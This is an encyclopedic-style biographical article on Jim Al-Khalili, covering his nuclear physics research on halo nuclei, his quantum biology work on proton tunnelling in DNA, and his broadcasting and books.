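# Jim Al-Khalili: physicist, broadcaster and commentator on artificial intelligence

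## University career and research on atomic nuclei

Jim Al-Khalili (born in Baghdad in 1962) is a British theoretical physicist, author and broadcaster. He is Distinguished Professor Emeritus of Physics at the University of Surrey, and since 2011 he has presented *The Life Scientific*, BBC Radio 4's series of interviews with scientists. He first studied the reactions of atomic nuclei and later moved to quantum biology, the study of whether living things depend on quantum effects beyond those found in all ordinary chemistry. The public knows him better for his books and documentaries, and he has also become a commentator on artificial intelligence.

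Al-Khalili settled in Britain in 1979 and studied at Surrey, where he earned a physics degree in 1986 and a doctorate in nuclear reaction theory in 1989. He then held a two-year fellowship at University College London. He returned to Surrey in 1991, became a lecturer in 1992, and in 1994 won a five-year research fellowship from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funding body. He gained a permanent post in 1999, according to *Jim Al-Khalili OBE*, a King's College London profile from his time as a cultural fellow there. In 2005 Surrey gave him a personal chair in physics and its first chair in public engagement in science, which became his base for broadcasting. He took early retirement in 2024.

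### Deuterons and the few-body model

His thesis was about deuterons, which are nuclei made of one proton and one neutron. Experimenters at the Saclay laboratory in France had been firing beams of deuterons at heavier nuclei. The beams were polarised, meaning that the deuterons' spins tended to point the same way, so the data showed how the scattering depended on spin as well as on angle. Al-Khalili (1989), in *Intermediate energy deuteron elastic scattering from nuclei in a three-body model*, considered scattering from nickel-58 and calcium-40 at energies of 400 and 700 MeV (million electronvolts). The scattering was elastic, meaning that it left both the deuteron and the target nucleus in their original states.

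In such a collision, the target acts separately on the deuteron's proton and neutron, and the weakly bound pair can stretch or break apart as it passes. The simplest calculation works badly because it treats the deuteron as one smooth ball, with a single force between ball and target. Al-Khalili and Nunes (2003) report in their review, *Reaction models to probe the structure of light exotic nuclei*, that models built on average densities fail to generate the forces needed to describe this kind of scattering.

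A few-body model treats a nucleus as a few separate interacting parts instead of one smooth object. In deuteron scattering, the three bodies are the proton, the neutron and the target. The model needs the wave function of the proton-neutron pair, which gives the likelihood of each arrangement of the two particles. It also needs data from other experiments on how a lone proton or neutron scatters from the same target at the same speed. In Al-Khalili's model, the collision can knock the pair into a state in which the two spins oppose each other, and then back again, and he found that this process mattered for reproducing the spin data.

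### Lithium-11

Soon after his return to Surrey, he applied the same approach to halo nuclei. A halo nucleus has a compact core and one or more weakly bound neutrons (or protons) spread far outside it. The first sign of them came in 1985, when experimenters sent beams of lithium isotopes into carbon and other targets and measured how readily they reacted. *Nuclear Radii of Unstable Nuclei* (Alkhazov, Shabelski and Novikov, 2011) reprints the carbon results as areas in millibarns. A millibarn is a tenth of a square femtometre, and a femtometre (fm) is 10⁻¹⁵ metres. Between lithium-6 and lithium-9, three extra neutrons raise the figure from 688 to 796 millibarns, and two more, in lithium-11, raise it to 1040.

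Lithium-11 is a lithium-9 core with two outlying neutrons, and it has a half-life of 8.8 milliseconds. *First Penning trap mass measurement of the exotic halo nucleus Li* (2008) reports that removing both neutrons takes only 0.369 MeV. Removing a single nucleon (a proton or neutron) from a stable nucleus typically takes 6 to 8 MeV. The two neutrons spread far from the core because they are so weakly bound. Beyond the range of the nuclear force, the chance of finding a neutron at distance r falls off roughly as e^(−2κr), where κ grows with the square root of the binding energy. A neutron bound twenty times more weakly therefore has a tail more than four times as long.

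No two of the three parts would bind alone. Two neutrons fly apart, and so do a neutron and a lithium-9 nucleus. Physicists call such a nucleus Borromean, after three linked rings that all come free if any one is cut. *Halos and related structures* (2012) calls few-body models "a natural first choice" for halos, because the system divides into a core and particles that can tunnel out of it, reaching places that an energy barrier would put off limits in classical physics.

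Laser measurements support this picture of separate bodies. All of lithium's protons are in the core, so two extra neutrons would leave the spread of electric charge unchanged if the core stayed still in the middle. But Sanchez, Nortershauser and colleagues (2006), in *Nuclear Charge Radii of 9,11Li*, found that the charge radius grows from 2.216 fm in lithium-9 to 2.467 fm in lithium-11. The usual explanation is largely that the core circles the common centre of mass when the neutrons are off to one side. Disturbance of the core itself probably also contributes.

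### From a reaction rate to a radius

Lithium-11 decays too quickly to serve as a target, so physicists use it as the beam. They count how many of the nuclei lose nucleons in passing through a layer of carbon, and convert the count into a cross section, the effective area for a collision between one beam nucleus and one carbon nucleus. A larger nucleus has a larger cross section. Getting from there to a radius takes a theory, and for fast beams the standard one is Glauber's, in which the particles travel through the target in nearly straight lines. It gives the cross section as

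σ = 2π ∫ b [1 − T(b)] db

Here b is the distance by which the centres of the two nuclei would miss each other, and T(b), the transparency, is the chance that they pass at that distance without reacting. The formula divides the target into thin rings and adds up the chance of a reaction in each. Physicists assume a size for the beam nucleus, calculate σ, compare it with the measured value and adjust the size until the two agree. They then quote the root-mean-square matter radius, which is the square root of the average squared distance of the nucleons from the centre.

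The result then depends on the transparency, T(b). Early analyses treated both nuclei as smooth clouds of average density, with a transparency that fell exponentially as the overlap between the clouds increased. In *Matter radii of light halo nuclei* (1996), Al-Khalili and his Surrey colleague Jeff Tostevin argued that each collision instead involves a single arrangement of the halo nucleus's core and neutrons. At 800 MeV per nucleon, lithium-11 crosses the carbon nucleus so fast that its halo neutrons, with energies of only 10 to 40 MeV inside the lithium nucleus, hardly move during the crossing. In many of the possible arrangements, the neutrons and the core all miss the target, even though the averaged cloud would overlap it.

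For each arrangement of the core and two neutrons, the few-body calculation finds the amplitude (the quantity whose square is a probability) for each of them to get past the target, and multiplies the three amplitudes together. It then averages the product over all arrangements, weighted by the wave function, and squares the result.

The order of these steps affects the result, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that in half the arrangements everything misses the target, with amplitude 1, and in the other half the amplitude is e⁻¹, or 0.37. The average amplitude is 0.68, and its square gives a 47% chance of passing unharmed. The smooth-cloud method averages the exponents first, which gives an amplitude of e^(−0.5), or 0.61, and a 37% chance. It therefore overestimates the chance of a reaction, giving 63% instead of 53%.

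Al-Khalili and Nunes cite a proof by Johnson and Goebel that, for a given halo wave function and strongly absorbed particles, the average-density method always overestimates the cross section. A few-body calculation makes the nucleus more transparent, so only a larger nucleus can fit the same data. Al-Khalili and Nunes admit that this looks wrong at first, because a few-body model lets the nucleus break up, and an extra way to react should mean more reactions and a smaller inferred radius.

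### The 1996 radius and its reception

In their 1996 paper, Al-Khalili and Tostevin credit two earlier groups with recognising that the average-density method overestimates reactions. One of those groups had treated the two halo neutrons as a single unit, which was too crude to yield a reliable number. Al-Khalili and Tostevin calculated one using realistic three-body wave functions.

They first chose a size for the lithium-9 core that reproduced its measured cross section on carbon, 796 millibarns, and checked that their figure for a single nucleon on carbon, 231 millibarns, also agreed with experiment. Then they applied both methods to a series of increasingly large candidate wave functions for lithium-11 to find the size at which each method reproduced the measured cross section of 1060 ± 10 millibarns. The average-density method gave about 3.1 fm, in line with the tabulated radius of 3.10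 ± 0.17 fm. The few-body method gave 3.55 ± 0.10 fm, which is 14.5% larger, and the two error ranges do not overlap. The few-body method also raised the radius of beryllium-11, which has one halo neutron, by 7% to 2.90 fm, and that of boron-8, a candidate for a one-proton halo, by 4.6% to 2.50 fm.

Some models of lithium-11 placed the halo neutrons partly in states without orbital angular momentum, where they spread further out. These models correctly predicted the momenta of the lithium-9 fragments left when lithium-11 breaks up, but they had seemed to make the nucleus too big. With the larger radius of 3.55 fm, they fit both the momentum data and the size data. Al-Khalili, Tostevin and Thompson published a longer paper, *Radii of halo nuclei from cross section measurements*, in October 1996.

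Later specialists accept the direction of the correction. *Sensitivity of reaction cross sections to halo nucleus density distributions* (2013) calls it well known that the average-density method significantly overestimates cross sections, "especially for the case of halo nuclei", and Alkhazov and colleagues reach the same conclusion. Isao Tanihata, whose group had tabulated the smaller radius, later co-wrote a review that discusses the few-body treatment as a correction to the older methods.

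A different experiment supports the size of the correction. At the GSI laboratory in Darmstadt, physicists sent lithium-11 through hydrogen gas and measured how it scattered off protons at small angles. The way the scattering varies with angle gives separate information about the core and the halo, which a single reaction rate cannot provide. Alkhazov and colleagues report a core radius of 2.52 fm and a halo radius of 5.98 fm. In *Lasers take a measure of halo nucleus*, Johnston (2009) repeats a popular comparison that lithium-11 is about as wide as a uranium nucleus. The halo radius shows that this is true of the reach of the outer neutrons. The matter radius is much smaller because it averages over all eleven nucleons, nine of which are in the core.

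| How physicists obtained the lithium-11 matter radius | Radius (fm) |
|---|---|
| Reaction rate, average-density method | 3.10 ± 0.17 |
| Reaction rate, few-body method (1996) | 3.55 ± 0.10 |
| Proton scattering, no added tail | 3.42 ± 0.11 |
| Proton scattering, long tail from theory | 3.71 ± 0.20 |
| Proton scattering, smaller tail | 3.60 ± 0.20 |

All three proton results are higher than the old value, and the 1996 figure falls within their range. The proton results still depend partly on theory, however. Proton scattering is barely sensitive to the outermost one per cent or so of the matter, which affects the radius considerably because the radius depends on squared distance. The analysts had to take the shape of this outer region from calculations.

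The explanation for the error is less certain than the number. Al-Khalili and Tostevin attribute the error to neglecting correlations between the core and the halo neutrons. Alkhazov and colleagues point out that a complete evaluation of Glauber's theory, by random sampling of nucleon positions, gives practically the same cross section for lithium-11 on carbon in the ordinary and few-body versions. Special correlations in the halo make only a small difference. On this account, the main mistake was averaging the density before calculating the collision, which the few-body method avoided by giving the neutrons definite positions.

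A dispute over helium took a similar course. In 1998 Al-Khalili and Tostevin reanalysed proton scattering from helium-6 and helium-8 and found radii about 0.2 fm larger than the 2.30 and 2.45 fm published by the experimental team, which included Alkhazov. They attributed the difference to including few-body correlations and the correct long tails in the density. The team replied that correlations hardly affected the data and that the tails accounted for the difference. Adding tails raised its own radii to 2.45 and 2.53 fm. By 2003 Al-Khalili and Nunes agreed that correlations were unimportant in these measurements, but maintained that densities without proper tails made helium-6 about 10% too small.

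Al-Khalili and Tostevin had called for a re-examination of all such data, but it came slowly. Fifteen years later, the table of radii from reaction rates compiled by Alkhazov and colleagues still used average-density values throughout, with 3.12 ± 0.16 fm for lithium-11, even though they explain in the same text what is wrong with the method. Part of the reason may be that a complete calculation takes far more computing time. *Reaction and interaction nucleus-nucleus cross sections in the complete Glauber theory* (2025) finds that the inferred halo radius of lithium-11 shifts by 0.13 fm, about 2%, depending on whether one counts collisions that disturb only the target.

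In his last years at Surrey, when he worked mostly on biology and the foundations of quantum mechanics, Al-Khalili returned to the deuteron. With Natalia Timofeyuk and M. J. Dinmore he studied reactions in which a deuteron transfers its neutron to a target nucleus. Physicists use these reactions to study how stars make elements. In 2021 they found that uncertainties in the models could change the calculated results by up to 40% at a deuteron energy of 12 MeV and up to 100% near 60 MeV. He also worked with Yang Hong Li and Paul Stevenson on quantum computing methods for nuclear structure. Their 2024 study of helium-4 used a simplified nuclear force and a simulated quantum computer, and reproduced the result of an ordinary algorithm.

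## Quantum biology and the direction of time

In a 2023 conference abstract, Al-Khalili asked fellow quantum biologists whether life has evolved to use quantum effects, or to keep them from interfering, in ways that lifeless matter "of equivalent complexity" does not. The best evidence that such effects matter in living things comes from enzymes. Scholes and Fleming report in *What is quantum biology?* (2026) that some enzyme reactions can run orders of magnitude faster with ordinary hydrogen than with deuterium, its heavier isotope. This points to quantum tunnelling through the reaction's energy barrier, because heavier particles tunnel less readily. Al-Khalili has worked mainly on whether tunnelling also causes mutations in DNA, for which the evidence is much weaker.

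### The 1999 paper on mutation

His interest began in the late 1990s, when he met Johnjoe McFadden, a microbiologist at Surrey. McFadden's team had found that a relative of the tuberculosis bacterium, when nearly deprived of oxygen, seemed to acquire one particular mutation more often than others. In standard evolutionary theory, mutations arise at random, whether or not they would help. *Solving Biology's Mysteries Using Quantum Mechanics*, a 2014 magazine feature by Merali, describes a similar, earlier anomaly. In 1988 John Cairns and colleagues at Harvard spread *E. coli* that could not digest lactose on plates where lactose was the only food. The bacteria acquired the ability to digest it faster than chance seemed to allow, a phenomenon biologists call adaptive mutation.

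Most of Surrey's physicists thought looking for a quantum explanation was ridiculous. But Al-Khalili met McFadden weekly in a Starbucks to discuss one, and in 1999 they published *A quantum mechanical model of adaptive mutation*. They started from the chemist Per-Olov Löwdin's 1963 proposal that tunnelling could cause errors in copying DNA.

Hydrogen bonds between pairs of bases hold the two strands of DNA together. Adenine (A) pairs with thymine (T), and guanine (G) with cytosine (C). In each bond, a hydrogen nucleus (a single proton) lies between the two bases, closer to one of them. It could also settle near the other base, so a graph of its energy against its position has two wells with a barrier between them. Its usual position is in the deeper well.

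If one proton crosses the barrier and another crosses the opposite way in a neighbouring bond, both bases become tautomers, forms that differ from the usual ones in the position of a hydrogen atom. That position affects which partner a base will fit. To copy its DNA, a cell separates the strands and builds a new partner for each. The tautomer of guanine can pair with thymine instead of cytosine, in a shape so like a normal pair that it can escape the cell's checks. When the DNA is next copied, the thymine pairs with adenine, and an A–T pair replaces the original G–C pair.

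For a simple rectangular barrier, the chance that a particle tunnels through at each attempt is roughly

probability ≈ exp(−2d√(2mV)/ħ)

Here d is the width of the barrier, m is the mass of the particle, V is the height of the barrier above the particle's energy, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If a barrier is 0.4 electronvolts (eV) high and 0.05 nanometres wide, for example, a proton has about a 1 in a million chance of getting through. A deuteron, which is twice as heavy, has a chance of about 3 in a billion. The proton vibrates tens of trillions of times a second, so even a 1 in a million chance is not small. But the result is very sensitive to the shape of the barrier, and another 0.01 nanometres of width would make the proton's chance 16 times smaller.

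### Lactose as a measurement

Quantum mechanics describes the proton as in a superposition, a combination of both positions, until something in its surroundings registers where it is. McFadden and Al-Khalili extended this idea to the whole cell, proposing that a starving bacterium could remain in a superposition of mutated and unmutated states and that lactose would act as a measurement.

McFadden and Al-Khalili, in *RE: Book Review of 'Quantum Evolution'* (2001), explain the idea with a million particles in a box containing two wells. About ten are in the second well at any moment, and looking at them changes nothing, because particles cross in both directions. But if someone removes those particles, others cross to replace them, and repeated removal eventually empties the first well. Lactose has a similar effect in the bacteria, because a cell with the helpful mutation begins to grow and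 cannot go back, while the others remain free to tunnel again.

The particles in the box would behave the same way if heat carried them over the barrier. The biological version is quantum because of the assumption that a cell can try out a mutation without being committed to it. This requires the proton, the copied DNA and the resulting protein to stay in superposition together, which the 1999 paper supposed they could do for 1 to 100 seconds.

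In *Quantum Evolution*, a review of McFadden's book of the same name, Donald (2001) argued that no cell could do this. The mutant protein contains the amino acid histidine where the normal one has arginine, which has one more nitrogen atom and five more hydrogen atoms. In a warm fluid, the surrounding molecules would quickly respond to this difference and destroy the superposition. This loss of quantum coherence through interaction with the surroundings is called decoherence. Donald also rejected the estimate of 1 to 100 seconds, which relied on how slowly proton spins exchange energy with their surroundings, but heat affects a proton's position much more easily than its spin.

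In their reply, McFadden and Al-Khalili conceded that their argument was "indeed weak" where they had extended an estimate for one proton to a whole cell. They also accepted that their case depended on finding quantum states in living cells. They cited encouraging results, including a report of superconductivity in carbon-60 at 117 kelvin. The journal *Science* retracted the report in 2002 after an inquiry found that its lead author, Jan Hendrik Schön, had fabricated data.

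The biological puzzle also became less clear. According to Merali, there were suggestions that unhelpful mutations might become more common in the starving bacteria too, in which case no mechanism would be needed to favour the useful ones. *Quantum Biology at the Cellular Level* (2013) lists several ordinary explanations, including slow repair of mismatched bases and a temporary rise in the overall mutation rate, and reports that biologists had not agreed on one. McFadden and Al-Khalili lost interest and returned to their other work. In *Proton Tunnelling in DNA Mutation*, McFadden describes the 1999 paper as "entirely theoretical".

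### Modelling the proton and its surroundings

When Al-Khalili returned to the subject, he worked on the more manageable problem of how one proton moves between two wells while its surroundings disturb it. He treated the proton as an open quantum system, which means his model included the effect of its surroundings. This problem does not require a whole cell to stay coherent.

Godbeer, Al-Khalili and Stevenson (2013), in *Quantum measurement and thermally assisted proton tunnelling*, modelled two benzoic acid molecules joined by a pair of hydrogen bonds, a well-studied system that resembles a DNA base pair. The barrier between the proton's two energy wells was 0.077 eV high, and one well was 0.008 eV deeper than the other. In one set of calculations, they erased the coherence between the wells at regular intervals, as if measuring which side the proton was on. In another, they coupled the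 proton continuously to a bath of vibrations at a chosen temperature. Without any influence from the surroundings, the two methods agreed to one part in 100,000.

Godbeer and colleagues found that, over a certain range of temperatures, the surroundings made the proton tunnel faster. Some physicists had expected frequent checks to hold it in place. But disturbance can lift a proton to a higher energy, where it gets through the barrier more easily. Warmth and noise therefore do not rule out tunnelling, although the barrier in a G–C pair is about nine times higher than the one in this model.

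In *An Open Quantum Systems approach to proton tunnelling in DNA* (2021; published in a journal in 2022), Slocombe, Sacchi and Al-Khalili studied the G–C pair. They left out A–T because its tautomer is extremely unstable. Using quantum chemistry, they calculated a barrier of 0.704 eV from the usual form and 0.270 eV from the tautomer, whose energy well is 0.435 eV higher. They assumed that the transfer of one proton limits the rate and that the other proton then follows. They then coupled the proton to a bath representing the surrounding water and calculated how often it would cross the barrier.

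| G–C pair | Crossing over the barrier only | With tunnelling |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the tautomer, per second | 7.6 | 761,000 |
| Changes back, per second | 169 million | 17 trillion |
| Half-life of the usual form | 0.09 seconds | 0.9 microseconds |
| Half-life of the tautomer | 4 nanoseconds | 41 femtoseconds |

Slocombe and colleagues put the chance of finding a pair in its tautomeric form at 1.73 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 5,800. Spontaneous mutations are much rarer, at about 1 in 100 million base pairs, and they attribute the gap to the cell's efficient DNA repair.

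The probability of 1 in 5,800 comes from a correction for zero-point energy, the energy of motion that a particle keeps even at absolute zero. The correction replaces the thermal energy, about 0.026 eV at room temperature, with a quantity close to 0.05 eV. This raises the probability from exp(−0.435/0.026), about 5 × 10⁻⁸, to exp(−0.435/0.05), about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. Tunnelling does not contribute to the increase, because it speeds up crossing in both directions by the same factor of about 100,000 and leaves the ratio of the two rates at 4.5 × 10⁻⁸.

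Slocombe and colleagues argue that quantum effects can move the true balance far from what the energies alone imply, and report that the quantum correction changes the result by a factor of 10,000. But they estimate the size of the correction from the shape of the deeper well, so their main result depends on that estimate also being valid for the other well.

A measurement would help, but they wrote that no experimental rates for G–C were available. Yet Gheorghiu, Coveney and Arabi had described their simulated rates as consistent with recent experimental data in *The influence of base pair tautomerism on single point mutations* (2020).

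### When the strands separate

A tautomer can cause a mutation only if it still exists when the DNA strands separate. The enzyme helicase takes much longer than 100 nanoseconds to separate them, and Gheorghiu and colleagues, among others, had argued that few tautomers, if any, would survive. Slocombe and colleagues replied that the lifetime of any one tautomer is irrelevant, because new ones form so quickly that a constant small share of base pairs is in tautomeric form on reaching the helicase.

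This reply is incomplete. A hundred nanoseconds is more than two million times the tautomer's half-life, so a tautomer that exists when separation begins will almost certainly have changed back before it ends. The outcome depends on the balance between the two forms when the gap becomes too wide for a proton to cross, and by then the bonds have stretched and the wells have changed shape.

In another 2022 paper, written with Max Winokan, the group modelled the separation of the strands and found that it could stabilise the G–C tautomers, which would make mutations more likely. Winokan, Slocombe and colleagues (2023), in *Multiscale simulations reveal the role of PcrA helicase*, then added a bacterial helicase to the model. They used quantum mechanics for the proton transfer and simpler molecular simulation for the surroundings. Their results suggested instead that the protein around the DNA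 could suppress the mutagenic forms.

In *Does life know about quantum mechanics?*, a summary of one of his talks, Al-Khalili writes that life may have evolved ways to control mutations caused by tunnelling. If so, life would be keeping a quantum effect from interfering. However, the simulations cover only one enzyme, and the suppression could be a side effect of how a helicase holds DNA. A stronger test would be to alter the helicase and see whether the bacteria mutate more often.

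### The standard of proof

In 2014 McFadden and Al-Khalili were preparing to compare ordinary DNA with DNA containing deuterium. If tunnelling causes mutations, the heavier DNA should mutate less. By 2021 Slocombe and colleagues thought this kind of test was hard to interpret, because deuterated solvents also change the viscosity around proteins and can impair gene expression. They recommended nuclear magnetic resonance, which other researchers had already used on mismatched G–T pairs.

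In *Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum*, Gassab, Adams and colleagues (2026) require that a quantum effect be necessary to explain something biologists can observe under realistic conditions. Tunnelling in some enzymes is among the few cases they call mature. For mutation, they find good support in the quantum chemistry of hydrogen bonds, but little modelling that connects moving protons to the number of mutations. The enzyme that builds the new DNA strand selects each base, checks its fit and often removes mistakes afterwards, so a change in the number of tautomers might not affect the final mutation rate. They call for experiments that follow this enzyme's work in stages while varying the temperature and the hydrogen isotope. These would also have to constrain the tautomers' lifetimes and separate the initial choice of base from later proofreading.

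### *Life on the Edge* and the training centre

McFadden and Al-Khalili presented the field to the public in *Life on the Edge* (2014). The book appeared in 16 languages and was shortlisted for the Royal Society Winton Book Prize, according to *The real history of quantum biology* (2018). In *Bringing the quantum to life*, Varela (2015) praised its scholarship and distinguished its well-supported examples from the much more speculative ideas that she said took up about a third of the book. These included mutation by tunnelling and a quantum search for the first self-replicating molecule, and she wrote that McFadden and Al-Khalili rightly labelled them as speculation.

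| Subject in the book | Varela, 2015 | Gassab and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnelling in enzymes | Solid experimental backing | Mature in some reactions |
| Energy transfer in photosynthesis | Quantum mechanics may help to explain it | Repeatable signals, but disputed importance |
| Birds' magnetic sense | Not fully understood | Workable theory, with key molecules uncertain |
| Smell | Not fully understood | Mostly theoretical |
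| Mutation by proton tunnelling | Speculative | Plausible chemistry, with no proven effect on mutation rates |

The evidence on photosynthesis has shifted. Experiments led by Graham Fleming in 2007 suggested that energy travels through the light-gathering molecules along many paths at once, and McFadden called these and later results "jaw-dropping". Fleming and Scholes now conclude that coherence contributes "in a subtle way" and seems to optimise the process rather than greatly speed it up. Al-Khalili's talk summary makes a stronger claim, presenting the many-paths account as a quantum trick that plants and bacteria use.

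In 2018 Surrey used £1 million from the Leverhulme Trust to open a doctoral training centre in quantum biology, which it described as the world's first. Al-Khalili and McFadden directed the centre together until 2024. Slocombe and Winokan belonged to it when they worked on DNA.

### The arrow of time

Al-Khalili's work on decoherence also led him to ask why time has a direction. In 2021 Surrey announced a US$3 million grant from the John Templeton Foundation for a project on the arrow of time, quantum thermodynamics and quantum biology, which he led with his colleague Andrea Rocco. In a 2023 preprint, they and two co-authors modelled a particle in a double well whose surroundings lost energy to a wider environment. With the wells held fixed, the particle decohered more slowly when its surroundings lost energy faster.

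The basic equation of quantum mechanics works equally well forwards and backwards in time, but in practice decoherence runs only one way. As a proton interacts with the water around it, the two become entangled, meaning neither has a complete quantum description of its own. The proton's coherence spreads among a vast number of molecules and does not return.

In *The Decoherent Arrow of Time and the Entanglement Past Hypothesis* (2024), Al-Khalili and the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen examined the idea that this direction comes from the way the universe began. Physicists measure entanglement by entanglement entropy, which is zero for two particles that each have a definite quantum state of their own and ln 2, or about 0.69, for a fully entangled pair of two-state particles. If the parts of the early universe were almost unentangled, their interactions would overwhelmingly tend to create more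 entanglement. Similarly, a standard explanation of why heat flows from hot things to cold ones is that the universe began with very low thermodynamic entropy.

The hypothesis does not explain why the universe would have begun with so little entanglement. The amount of entanglement also depends on how one divides the universe into parts, so the hypothesis needs a reason to prefer one division over another.

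The hypothesis that Al-Khalili examined with Chen derives the direction of decoherence from the universe's initial state and does not require time itself to have a direction. Al-Khalili's own view goes further. In *Jim Al-Khalili on Time, Quantum, Biology, and Cosmology*, an interview by Carroll (2026) about Al-Khalili's book *On Time*, he said that time's direction is "baked into the universe as part of time" and does not merely emerge.

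## Broadcasting, books and public offices

Al-Khalili was still working on halo nuclei when he began to speak to the public. As the Institute of Physics's lecturer for schools and colleges in 1998, he talked about black holes, wormholes and time travel, and a year later he published his first popular book, on the same subjects. He has since become best known as a radio interviewer.

### *The Life Scientific*

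Each episode of *The Life Scientific* is a 28-minute interview with a living scientist about their life and research, with anecdotes from other people. The first, on 11 October 2011, featured Paul Nurse, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist who was then president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. By 10 November 2026 the programme had reached 366 episodes. According to the University of Surrey's *Professor Al-Khalili celebrates 10 years of The Life Scientific* (2021), the guests in its first decade included 11 Nobel laureates, four presidents of the Royal Society and three chief scientific advisers. Gresham College's *Professor Jim Al-Khalili CBE FRS* gives the audience as two million listeners a week.

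Al-Khalili uses his guests' lives to interest listeners in their science, as in an April 2026 episode with the palaeontologist Dean Lomax. The programme description on Live Radio UK's *The Life Scientific* page begins with Lomax's childhood in Doncaster, where he loved fossils but failed several school exams, and his teachers told him he would never make it as a palaeontologist. It then turns to his discoveries of ichthyosaurs, marine reptiles from the age of the dinosaurs. According to the same page, Al-Khalili usually asks his guests what motivates them and what their discoveries might do for people in future.

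This approach works less well for disputed science, because no second expert is there to disagree. In 2019 Al-Khalili was the guest, interviewed by the geneticist Adam Rutherford. The description in *Jim Al-Khalili's Life Scientific* calls his finding that halo nuclei were larger than physicists had thought his "little eureka moment". The version on Global Player's *Jim Al-Khalili on HIS life scientific* page describes the evidence for quantum biology as "stacking up" and cites photosynthesis, where the case has since weakened. Al-Khalili admitted that the idea might be a red herring, but the format largely depends on guests to raise such doubts themselves.

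Voice of the Listener & Viewer (VLV), which campaigns for quality in broadcasting, named the programme the best radio programme of 2013 and gave Al-Khalili its award for the best individual contribution to radio. In April 2026 VLV named it the best radio news and factual programme of 2025. The group's members choose the winners (VLV, 2026), so the awards are good evidence that committed listeners think highly of the programme.

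### Television

Most of Al-Khalili's documentaries explain physics or chemistry by telling how people discovered it. *Atom* (2007), a three-part series for BBC Four, covers the scientists who worked out what atoms are and how they behave. *Chemistry: A Volatile History* (2010), which was nominated for a Bafta, and *Shock and Awe* (2011) take the same approach to chemistry and electricity. His films about the Sellafield nuclear site (2015) and Britain's nuclear bomb (2017) were closer to his original field.

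The three episodes of *Science and Islam* (2009) cover the history of science in the Islamic world from the eighth century to the fourteenth. Al-Khalili interviews specialists such as the historians George Saliba, Simon Schaffer and Amira Bennison.

Some of his later series, such as *The Joy of AI* (2018) and *Secrets of the Brain* (2025), are further from his own research. The BBC made *Secrets of the Brain*, which looks at theories of how the human brain evolved, with the Open University. He has also appeared as himself in *Cunk on Earth* (2022) and *Cunk on Life* (2024), spoof documentaries in which the comic character Philomena Cunk asks real experts absurd questions.

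### *Pathfinders* and Arabic science

Al-Khalili lived in Iraq until he was 16, and his book *Pathfinders* (2010) is about the history of science there. He argues that scholars in the medieval Islamic world did much more than preserve Greek learning for Europeans. Under the Abbasid caliphs, who ruled from Baghdad, they translated Greek, Persian and Indian works and then went beyond them in algebra, optics, medicine and astronomy. He calls this "Arabic science" because the scholars shared Arabic as a language, though many were Persian and some were Christians or Jews.

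One of his heroes is al-Biruni, who in the eleventh century found a way to measure the Earth from a single mountain. From the top of a mountain, the horizon lies slightly below the horizontal. If h is the mountain's height and θ is the angle of this dip, the Earth's radius is

R = h cos θ / (1 − cos θ)

Earlier methods had required measurements at two places far apart. Al-Biruni's geometry was brilliant, but he must have been lucky if his answer was within about 1% of the modern value, as popular accounts often say. From a hill 300 metres high the dip is only about half a degree, and an error of a sixtieth of a degree changes the calculated radius by 6%. Air also bends the light from the horizon, which typically makes the Earth seem about 15% too large.

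The book's American title, *The House of Wisdom*, refers to the institution in Baghdad that many popular histories describe as a great academy of translators. Dimitri Gutas, a historian of Arabic thought, had already challenged that description in *Greek Thought, Arabic Culture* (1998). He argued that the reliable sources show only a palace library and give no evidence that scholars translated Greek works there. This weakens the American title more than the book's main argument, since Gutas also found that the translation movement lasted more than two centuries and had support from across Baghdad's elite. The American subtitle's claim that Arabic science "gave us the Renaissance" also goes too far. Arabic works reached Europe in Latin translation, many in the twelfth century, but Renaissance scholars also recovered Greek texts directly from Byzantium.

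*Pathfinders* made the shortlist for the 2013 Warwick Prize for Writing. Al-Khalili's other shortlisted books are about science itself. They include *Life on the Edge* and *The World According to Physics* (2020), which an older Royal Society profile lists as a contender for the society's own book prize.

### *The Joy of Science* and *Sunfall*

*The Joy of Science* (2022) contains eight short lessons in thinking like a scientist. Al-Khalili tells readers to value evidence over opinion, to expect many issues to be more complicated than they look, and to be willing to change their minds. He insists that there are objective truths about the world, even though scientists are always somewhat uncertain about what they are. He considers admitting uncertainty a strength of science, and says that people who cite uncertainty to dismiss well-supported findings have misunderstood it.

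The most difficult lesson is to examine one's own biases before judging other people's views. Psychologists have found that people notice bias much more readily in others than in themselves, so a reader could agree with all the advice and apply it only to opponents. Scientists have the same weakness, and to correct it they rely on good habits and on institutions in which rivals repeat their experiments and reviewers look for mistakes. Someone reading the news alone has little of that help.

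His only novel, *Sunfall* (2019), is a thriller set in 2041. The Earth's magnetic field is failing, exposing the planet to radiation from space. Governments are hiding the danger, but a young Iranian hacker discovers the truth, and scientists try to restart the planet's core with beams of dark matter.

The premise exaggerates a real process. The magnetic field has reversed many times, most recently about 780,000 years ago, and it weakens during reversals. But a reversal usually takes thousands of years, and the atmosphere would still block most of the radiation. The more realistic danger is to satellites and power grids. Dark matter is a sensible choice for the rescue because it would pass through thousands of kilometres of rock almost unhindered. But it would also be very hard to use, because a beam of it would normally pass through the core without affecting it. No one has yet detected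 a particle of dark matter or made a beam of them.

### *On Time*

In *On Time* (September 2026), Al-Khalili returned to the subject of his first popular book. According to Yeovil Literary Festival's *Jim Al-Khalili* page, he compares time's role in three areas of physics. In quantum mechanics it is a label for when things happen, in general relativity it is a dimension inseparable from space, and in thermodynamics it is a direction.

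An extract from the book, published by Literary Hub as *Is Time Even Real?* (2026), sets out an old argument that time does not exist because none of its three parts exists. The past has gone and only records of it remain, the future has yet to happen, and the present is a boundary between them with no duration.

Al-Khalili rejects this conclusion and favours eternalism, the view that past, present and future are all equally real. In *A Minute with … Jim Al-Khalili, this year’s Royal Institution Christmas Lecturer* (Highfield, 2026), he compares time to a book. A reader on page 150 has some pages behind them and others ahead, but all the pages exist, and page 150 is special only to the reader. Physicists call this picture the block universe.

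Relativity provides the main argument for it, because people moving at different speeds disagree about which distant events are happening now. The disagreement grows with distance according to

Δt = vd/c²

where v is their relative speed, d is the distance to the events and c is the speed of light. Suppose that one person stands still while another walks past at 1.4 metres per second towards the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. Their versions of "now" in Andromeda differ by about four days. If neither version is privileged, it is hard to say that only the present exists. Some philosophers reply that there could be a privileged present that no experiment can detect.

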